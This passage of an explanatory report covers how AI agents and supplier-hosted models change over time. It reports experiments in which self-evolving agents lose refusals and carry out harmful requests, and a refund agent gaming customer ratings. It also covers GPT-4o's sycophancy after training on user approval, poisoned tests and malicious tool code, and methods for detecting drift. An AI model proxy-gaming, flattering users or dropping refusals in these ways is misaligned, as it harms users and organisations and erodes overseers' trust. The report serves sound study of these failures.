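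Designers choose *f* to maximise the agent's total utility over its tasks, typically how well it performs them. That objective has no term for keeping behaviour the agent already had, such as refusing a harmful request. Shao and colleagues call self-evolution "misevolution" when it deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. They looked for it in each of the four components, using models from 2024 and 2025.

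### Self-training

Self-training changes a model's weights. In the Absolute-Zero method, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, and learns from its attempts. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, identifies its recent failures and practises on tasks built around them.

Shao and colleagues ran standard safety tests on several models before and after self-training. Every model that had trained on its own data scored lower afterwards. To track the decline, they repeated Absolute-Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards. SEAgent changed more visibly. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, while the self-trained one carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

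The models became less safe even though the data they had generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. The training included no practice in refusing harmful requests, which may be why the models refused less often afterwards. A short round of safety training then raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Memory and the refund example

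Stored memory can make an agent less safe even if its weights never change. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent, work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and store the strategies it distilled from them. They then asked it for harmful code. Before it had any stored strategies, it refused 99.4% of these requests and complied harmfully with 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, complied harmfully with 20.6%, and did neither for the remaining 25%. This is one agent on one test, but the two conditions differ only in the stored strategies, so there is little doubt that the strategies caused the change.

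In one example, a customer service agent remembers that refunds coincided with good ratings and begins offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them.

The agent's notes can make this change look reasonable. In an invented example, the notes cover 100 cases. In 20 of them, the agent refunded customers whose parcels had never arrived, and their ratings averaged 4.9 out of 5. In the other 80 it gave an explanation, and the ratings averaged 3.6. If the agent searches its notes for what worked, it will find that refunds did. But the rating is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the shop's goal of solving customers' problems within its refund policy. It was a good proxy while only customers who were owed refunds got them. Once the agent gives refunds to raise its ratings, it will also refund customers who aren't owed money, and a manager who watches only the ratings will see an improvement.

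To test for this, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions with their feedback, and a new request for which the action that had worked before was wrong. They gave the cases to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models chose an action that harmed the user or the organisation 71.8% of the time. Without the history, no model chose a harmful action. In one medical case, the history showed that reassurance had worked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

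Because the researchers wrote these histories, the cases measure how strongly a model follows a misleading memory, but not how often such a memory would form. A smaller experiment addressed this by simulating 100 rounds of customer service, with ten test requests after every ten rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs contain an unreasonable refund that it granted between rounds 50 and 60 and that received a high rating. Self-training had reduced safety gradually, whereas here one episode was enough to cause the collapse.

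Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. Harmful choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its harmful compliance fell from 20.6% to 13.1%.

### Tools and workflows

Some agents write small programs while working and save them as tools for later. In 25 pairs of tasks, Shao and colleagues first gave an agent a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and then a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive crafted to write files outside that folder. Across eight models, the second job ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but in the results that is the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o.) Sometimes the saved tool was insecure. In other cases the tool was sound, but the agent skipped a check it should have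 made before using it.

Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. The team hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time, rising to 69.0% when it was explicitly told to assess each project's safety first.

Neither experiment compares an experienced agent with a fresh one, so they are better evidence of how a fault can enter a toolset than of drift. Drift would come later, as the agent keeps using the faulty tool on new tasks.

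The workflow experiment has measurements from before and after the system changed. Over 20 rounds, a program called AFlow searched for better ways to arrange a model's steps on ordinary coding problems. It started with a single call to the model. The best arrangement it found made three independent attempts, then combined them or selected among them in a further step. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful compliance rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

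Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured more detailed answers, which can make the new workflow harmful even though nothing in it looks dangerous. Working malware, for example, is more detailed than a harmless imitation. The selection step would also tend to pass over refusals. If each of three attempts had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step took any answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only 4.8% of requests (0.363³). This is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be luck, because three attempts at the same request are not really independent. Telling the selection step to consider safety reduced harmful compliance only to 77.5%.

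AFlow chose the workflow by its coding results, so AFlow's own scores would not have revealed any of this. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a revised version of a system can score better than the previous one on tests the system writes for itself, even when it does worse on protected tests.

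### Newer models and harmless experience

Suppliers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 40 cases of the same design to 11 newer models, all available by the end of January 2026. Several of the researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so this is not an independent check of its results. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices without and with the misleading memory.

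| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Mean of all 11 models | 48 → 81 | 1 → 89 | 0 → 64 | 1 → 32 |

Newer models as a group still made harmful choices, though one of them made none. Nearly half of the sales answers were harmful in the condition without memory, so the misleading history accounts for only part of the 81%. Each figure for a single model is based on about ten cases, and a language model judged the answers.

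A safety instruction reduced the mean in the service cases by only 9 percentage points, from 89% to 80%, and it made two models worse in sales. It worked much better against malicious software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of adopting them fell from 86% to 3% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 95% to 3%, but Seed-OSS-36B's stayed at 89%.

Better evidence on the effects of ordinary experience comes from a separate group's paper, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only, some on websites and some in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful tasks. They ran seven models with fixed weights on three safety tests, and the rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 combinations. In the browser test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5,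 so Sonnet's clean record in the 40 cases did not carry over to this kind of work. When agents kept collecting notes during the experiment, the rates rose early and stayed high over about 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which added notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to get something done, which made the agent more likely to act where it should have stopped. But some only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task that it would previously have failed by accident. These format fixes were the main cause in 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's household cases. Part of the measured loss of safety therefore comes from the agent becoming more competent. The harm is the same, but an agent that was safe only because it made mistakes needs a different remedy from one that has stopped refusing.

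Notes about past refusals limited the rise in unsafe behaviour, but they also made the agent less successful at harmless tasks because it began to refuse some of them.

What an agent experiences can also make it more cautious. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their own core instructions. At the time, 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. The team then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. All four models did slightly or considerably better than before. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell for 33% of the pages instead of 53%. This is a small counterexample, based on one rewritten file and 30 pages, to the idea that self-modification always makes agents less safe.

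### Drift within a long interaction

In all these cases the agent carries something from one task to the next. An agent can also change within a single long session, as the conversation fills its context (the text a model reads before producing its next output).

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, distinguishes three kinds of change in systems where several agents work together over many interactions.

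- Semantic drift is a gradual departure from the original intent. For example, an agent that writes financial reports shifts from stressing risks to stressing opportunities.
- Coordination drift is a breakdown in how agents share work, as when an agent that assigns tasks comes to favour one colleague and creates a bottleneck.
- Behavioural drift, in Rath's narrower sense of the term, is the appearance of new strategies. A compliance agent might start storing its intermediate results in the chat history instead of in its designated memory.

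Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures in four groups:

$$\text{ASI}_t = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

Each term is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. *C* covers response consistency, *T* the pattern of tool use, *I* coordination between agents, and *B* behavioural boundaries, including how often a human has to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

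In *Agent Drift*, Rath simulated 847 workflows, using synthetic labels for which answers were correct. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are hypotheses about real agents and don't estimate how often real agents drift.

The index can still be useful as a checklist, but its total can miss serious drift. If all three measures of tool use fell to zero and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which does not count as drift under Rath's rule.

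*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured persona drift, a departure from the manner a model's supplier trained it to have, using 57 long sessions with coding agents. People donated these sessions from their own work, most of it software engineering. A typical probe is "What's your favorite programming language?" A model may answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but name Python and explain why after hours of debugging.

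The team copied a session at several points, asked the question in the copy, and then discarded it, so that the question could not influence the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing which text had preceded it. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

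In a test of 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, 17 lost at least 0.30 points. For models measured at all 12 measurement points, the average gap between the real session and filler of the same length ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. The weights did not change, and length alone cannot explain the gap because the filler was equally long.

Ding and colleagues found that drift was often present at the first point they measured and did not build up from there. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a comparable effect, so the cause seems to be working text in general rather than anything the agent learned in a particular session. These results fit poorly with the usual account of persona drift, in which drift should increase steadily because the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes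 this explanation, which came from researchers studying LLaMA-2-70B in 2024. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites their work, which found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

Coding agents often compress their earlier conversation into a summary when space runs out, but doing so did not reliably remove the drift. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed an example of the expected format restored the original manner in nearly all the models measured. Tests with placebo exchanges suggested that part of this recovery may be a general effect of interrupting the session.

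A stated preference for Python is harmless, but some of the practical effects mattered more. In a chat without tools, the long history made models break instructions about output format and write longer answers. When the models continued the original task, the same history made their tool calls more accurate because it contained information about the work.

The topic of conversation also matters, though it is unclear how. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations and found the most drift in those about therapy and philosophy. The models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing. These findings and those of Ding and colleagues can both be right, because Ding and colleagues did not measure internal activity but rated answers to personal questions after real work.

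### Is the agent only following its context?

A sceptic could object that none of this is drift unless the weights change. A language model is supposed to respond to the text in front of it. If someone adds notes that praise refunds, it offers refunds, and if someone removes them, it stops. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, with *A* for the output, the agent computes

$$A = \pi\big([x;\ M(x)]\big)$$

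where *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) is the set of notes retrieved for it, and *π* is the fixed model. Given the same task and the same notes, its behaviour is the same as ever.

The objection describes the mechanism accurately when the weights are fixed, but it counts the notes as an input, and the people an agent serves do not supply the notes. If the notes belong to the system, the office now responds differently when a claimant sends the same claim *x*, and it will continue to do so for later claimants. This meets the definition of behaviour drift. The objection does hold for persona drift within one session, because that drift ends when the session does.

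The distinction also matters for testing. If the office reruns its release test on a copy of the assistant with an empty memory, the copy will pass, but the test won't cover the effect of the six months of notes stored by the assistant that claimants use.

To find out what kind of change has occurred, an organisation can copy the agent and reset the copy one component at a time, running the same stored requests after each reset.

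| Step | If the old behaviour returns here, the change lay in |
|---|---|
| Start a new session and keep the memory | the conversation |
| Clear the memory | stored experience |
| Restore the original tools, workflow and instruction files | the agent's changes to its own equipment |
| Restore the original weights | self-training |
| None of these restores it | something outside the agent's own updates, such as a supplier's new model version |

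Each step needs repeated runs, because the output varies by chance. It also helps to replace deleted notes with neutral text of the same length, and then to put the notes back to see whether the change returns.

Zhao and colleagues did something close to the second step. They removed the retrieved notes and lengthened the standing instructions to compensate. GPT-4o's unsafe rate in the browser test had risen from 37% to 51% in this experiment, and it fell back to 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate had risen from 17% to 22% and returned to 17%. The content of the notes had caused the increases, which were reversible.

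Clearing the memory can also show that memory did not cause a change in behaviour. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models whose memories they had deliberately filled with a mixture of sound and misleading entries, and ran some of the models without memory as a control. On advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in the first round 67% of the time with the misleading memory and 27% without it. On tasks involving tools, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 77% of first-round cases with memory and 78% without, and both rates rose to 89% by the third round. The rise would have looked like drift to anyone who watched only the agent with memory, but it also happened without memory, apparently because the later requests were harder.

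If an agent's weights are fixed, deleting everything it has stored must restore its original behaviour. Testing the agent after a deletion therefore shows whether the organisation found everything. Liu and colleagues observed that agents built with the OpenClaw software kept what they had learned in six kinds of place, including new text files, logs, altered program code and their own core instructions. Emptying only the one labelled "memory" would have left the rest. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes a case that is harder to reverse, in which poisoned tests plant unsafe instructions that continue to affect later generations of a coding agent, even after further evolution on clean tasks.

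Clearing the memory deletes useful notes along with the harmful ones. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, propose storing dated snapshots of an agent's accumulated experience so that operators can trace how a habit arose. They illustrate this with a hypothetical refund agent and report no measurements. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, a snapshot from round 50 would have preserved everything the agent learned before the refund that misled it.

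Even a complete reset does not recover money already paid out or remove the cause. Customers will still give high ratings for refunds they were not owed, so an agent that learns from ratings can develop the same habit again.

No one knows how often this happens outside experiments. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 documented incidents involving deployed agents and found that reports rarely record properties such as persistence consistently enough to analyse. Without that information, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent learned to make a mistake after deployment or would have made it from the start.

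## Model updates made by a supplier

An organisation that leases a model controls few of the parts that determine its output. In the hypothetical benefits office, the letter-writing assistant sends each request to a supplier, whose computers run the language model and return a draft. The supplier can change the model, or any part of the system around it, without the office installing or approving anything. A change that the supplier doesn't tell its users about is called a silent update.

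### What can change behind one name

The product name on the office's invoice covers several parts, and a change to any of them can alter the letters.

- The weights change whenever the supplier trains the model further, which can alter the answer to any request.
- System instructions are text that the supplier places ahead of the customer's own. An added line asking for brevity could remove the letters' explanation of how to appeal.
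- Safety filters are separate programs that block requests or answers. If the supplier tightened a filter on violence, the assistant might stop drafting letters to claimants who have fled an abusive partner.
- Routing software decides which model or server handles a request. It might send requests that look easy to a cheaper model.
- Numerical precision is the number of digits the computers keep when they calculate.
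- Serving software runs the model and picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes.

Precision matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects everything after it. Suppose the model gives "must" a probability of 0.304 and "may" a probability of 0.296. Rounded to two decimal places, both are 0.30, and the software might now pick "may". A claimant would then read in her letter that she may send a payslip, when she has to. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but a long letter has many tokens, and an error could change the choice at any of them.

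### Fixed versions and their retirement

Suppliers often sell the same model under a dated and an undated name. The dated name refers to a fixed version, sometimes called a snapshot. The undated name always points to the newest version, so its behaviour can change suddenly. An office that has tested a model should normally use the dated name.

Even so, a dated model name may keep only the weights constant. The supplier can still change the filters, the routing or the serving software, and the faults at Anthropic described below affected models whose names had not changed.

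A fixed version also stops being available when the supplier retires it. Each old version takes up computers that the supplier could use for newer ones. In 2023, OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months and required developers to update regularly, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) complained about the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways.

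Fixing a version therefore postpones a change, but it also gives the office time to prepare. While both versions are available, staff can run the same claims through each and compare the letters. They can also check any other model that uses the old version's output, since that model may perform worse even if the new version is better. Much of this becomes impossible once the old version is retired, because the office never had the weights and cannot rerun its baseline. It needs to store the prompts, the settings and several outputs for each prompt before then. The retirement date and the notice the supplier must give are matters for the contract.

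If an office ran a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, it could keep using the model after the supplier retired it. But the office would have to maintain the serving software itself, and could introduce faults of its own.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of change between versions comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has long since replaced these models. The study gave every snapshot the same eight tasks, including mathematics, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, computer code and a medical licensing exam, with the randomness of the output set low.

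In one task, the models had to decide whether a number was prime. The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Chen and colleagues asked the questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model and instruction | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with steps | 84.0% | 51.1% |
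| GPT-4, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with steps | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to reason. Its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. The accuracy gap between the two versions was 32.9 percentage points with the instruction and 8.6 without it, so most of the fall came from the June version's failure to follow this common instruction.

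GPT-4 changed in other ways too. It became less willing to answer sensitive questions but better at questions that require combining several facts. James Zou, a co-author of the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Many readers nevertheless took the first version of the paper as evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that ability and behaviour are different. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, a long and expensive process that suppliers do not repeat for an existing model. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper, is done regularly, and can bring out or suppress an ability. A changed answer to one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the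 ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first test set, which contained only primes. A model that called every number prime would have scored 100% on it, and one that called every number composite would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing.

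In the revised figures, GPT-4's June score depended heavily on the choice of test numbers. The model recognised only about 12 of the 500 primes, so the same behaviour that scored 51.1% on the balanced set of primes and composites would have scored about 2.4% on primes alone.

Accuracy still fell on the balanced set, however. To reach 84.0%, the March version must have classified at least 340 of the 500 composites correctly, which seems to contradict the finding that it almost always answered "prime". The likely explanation is that Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, with no prime factor below 30, whereas about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have one. The March version could have rejected most ordinary composites by detecting a small factor, such as 2, and still answered "prime" when it found none.

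The two sides disagreed about a coding task for a similar reason. The June version of GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted the output as a failure if it did not run unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct, but they accepted that such a change can break a product that passes the output straight to another program. They also reproduced the June version's failure to reason step by step.

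Their criticism therefore does not weaken the evidence of behaviour drift, but the evidence of lost ability is weak. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the ability. An office in this position might be able to repair its system by rewriting its instructions, but it would first have to notice the change.

### An update trained on users' approval

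On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that agreed with users too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

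User ratings were part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning. A reward signal scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

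The refund agent described earlier went wrong in much the same way, but its notes affected only its own customers, while OpenAI changed a model used across ChatGPT.

OpenAI's tests before release included a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence, because a model trained to win approval will probably also win it in a trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave the positive trial results more weight than the testers' doubts.

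OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account does not include measured rates of sycophancy from before and after the update. Outsiders cannot check the explanation without access to the training.

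A model's habit can persist from one version to the next. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's engineers traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

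The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses contained. Training had applied the reward only to that personality, but goblin mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses generated without the personality.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Rewarded answers contained the word, and some answers written by the model then became training examples, which made the word even more likely. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training and showed the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding product.

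The goblins did little harm, but the case shows that a customer who chooses a plain style can still be affected by training meant for another style, and that a new version can inherit a fault whose cause the supplier has not yet found.

### Faults in the serving software

A supplier can also accidentally change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

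The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. At first the error affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had many bad answers while others had none.

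The second fault came from a wrong setting on one type of server, which sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who wrote in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer, or a user who asked for code might find an obvious error in it.

The third involved numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the software that prepared the calculation for the chips converted some steps to 32-bit numbers. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug. That bug occasionally made a fast method of finding the most probable tokens return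 completely wrong results. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated operations before and after it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's usual tests did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in a public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

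The share of requests affected by the routing error varied widely by access route. At its peak, the error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's, compared with 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests in Anthropic's worst hour. Testing the model through one route would therefore have given an organisation poor evidence of how it behaved through another.

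In spring 2026, Anthropic had a comparable problem in the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

| Change to Claude Code | In effect in 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, which users found less intelligent |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
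| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The deletion was supposed to happen once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug repeated it at every later turn, so the agent continued its work with almost no record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce.

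Only changes that users did not know about count as silent updates. Anthropic had announced inside the product that it was lowering the reasoning effort, and users could reverse this, though most kept the default. None of the three changes affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). A customer therefore has to record which product it uses as well as which model.

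Users' own records can help in such cases. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported. An organisation can do this kind of analysis only if it keeps logs of its agent's actions.

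### Personas replaced during a move

In the case mentioned earlier from *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, a team's research assistant lost three of its six specified personas when it moved to a new development environment.

The assistant searches an institutional archive of about 6,900 documents. Each persona rewrites the user's question in its own way, uses it to retrieve documents and interprets what it finds. For example, one looks for networks of people who worked together, and another looks for legal and constitutional issues. Replacing a persona can therefore change which documents a user sees and the tone of the answer, although the team did not measure this effect.

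Some of the replacements paired ethnically coded names with stereotyped roles, such as an East Asian name for a critic of technology. The team suspects that the new environment's AI assistant caused the substitutions but has not confirmed this. This is a single report by the system's builders, and it does not show how often such substitutions happen.

The builders can detect this kind of change comparatively easily because they own the specification and can compare the deployed list of personas with the approved one, line by line, after every move. A customer who leases a model usually can't inspect the supplier's weights, filters or routing and has to rely on the outputs.

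### Testing whether the model is still the same

A single changed letter proves little, because a language model's wording varies by chance. The office needs to know whether the model's current outputs come from the same distribution as those it stored at release. It can check this with a seven-step permutation test, which works out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

1. Choose prompts that resemble the system's real work, and record every setting.
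2. At release, send each prompt several times in fresh sessions and store the outputs.
3. On the later date, repeat this with the same prompts and settings.
4. Choose a measure of distance between two outputs. It could be 0 if both letters state the appeal deadline or both omit it, and 1 otherwise.
5. Calculate how much further apart outputs from different dates are than outputs from the same date:

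$$T = \sum_j \big(2\,D_j^{\text{old,new}} - D_j^{\text{old,old}} - D_j^{\text{new,new}}\big)$$

Here *D* is the average distance between two outputs for prompt *j*, taken from the dates shown.

6. Shuffle the date labels among the outputs for each prompt and calculate *T* again. Do this 999 times.
7. Count the shuffles in which *T* is at least as large as the real value, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the *p*-value, and a small one means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

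Suppose five letters from the release date all address the claimant by first name, and five new ones for the same claim all use the surname. There are 252 ways to divide ten letters into five old and five new. Only two of them put all the first-name letters in one group and all the surname letters in the other, so the exact *p*-value is 2/252, or 0.8%.

Ten outputs are enough here because every letter changed, but detecting smaller changes takes far more. The next table is for a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a letter states the deadline. It assumes independent letters, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change.

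| Rate at release | Rate now | Letters needed from each date |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | about 75 |
| 95% | 91% | about 640 |
| 80% | 77% | about 2,900 |

If the 3% drop that Anthropic found in April 2026 was three percentage points, a customer would have needed a test about as large as the one in the last row to detect it. Running that many requests costs money, and the office has to store the first batch before it knows whether it will need it.

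Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 100 had a 45% chance of containing no affected requests. The office would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one odd answer would not have been enough to establish a change. Spreading the requests over different hours and sessions also helps, since requests in one session may all reach the same server.

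A small *p*-value indicates that something has changed, but it doesn't identify the part responsible or show that the letters are worse, so the office still has to check the new outputs against its written requirements. A large *p*-value is reassuring only for the kinds of prompt in the test and for changes large enough to show up in the sample. A test of arithmetic questions, for example, could easily have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, however many times someone ran it.

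## Why improving one component can make the whole system worse

Many supplier updates are real improvements to a component, but they can still make the whole system worse. Accepting them seems safe if one assumes that when every part of a system is at least as good as before, the whole system must be too.

In ordinary software, engineers can often improve one module without making the whole system worse, because they can specify exactly what the module must do. Suppose a module sorts claims by claim number. The programs that call it use only the sorted list, so they get the same result if a faster module replaces it.

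Nobody can write an exact specification for a document reader. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) points out that engineers need machine learning precisely where they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic alone. They can set a statistical requirement, such as misreading at most 5% of forms, but two document readers can both meet it while misreading different forms. The components that use the output come to depend on one version's particular mistakes, because they were trained or tuned on that version's output. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

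### A better document reader

Suppose the document reader in the fictional benefits office gives each form a confidence score, and staff check every form that scores below 0.90. The old version misreads 5% of forms, but it usually gives those forms low scores, so staff catch 80% of its errors. A new version misreads only 3%, but it gives higher scores, including to forms it misreads, so staff catch only 20% of its errors.

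| Per 10,000 forms | Old version | New version | New version, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Caught by staff | 400 | 60 | 240 |
| Errors that reach a decision | 100 (1.0%) | 240 (2.4%) | 60 (0.6%) |

If *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that staff catch, the rate of errors reaching a decision is *e*(1 − *c*). The supplier can truthfully report that errors have fallen by two-fifths, even though the number that affect claimants has more than doubled. To bring that number back to its old level, staff would have to catch two-thirds of the new version's errors.

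The last column shows what might happen if the office raised the threshold to 0.97. This works if the new version, though more confident overall, is still less confident about the forms it misreads than about those it reads correctly. Staff would also have to check every correctly read form with a confidence below 0.97, so their workload might grow. If the new version is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, no threshold will help much, because catching two-thirds of the errors would mean checking about two-thirds of all forms. The office can find out which is the case by running the new version on forms with known contents before it switches.

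### When retraining does not help

Resetting a threshold adjusts the next step to its new input. If the next step is a model, it can instead be retrained on that input. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining can also fail, although it seems a more thorough remedy.

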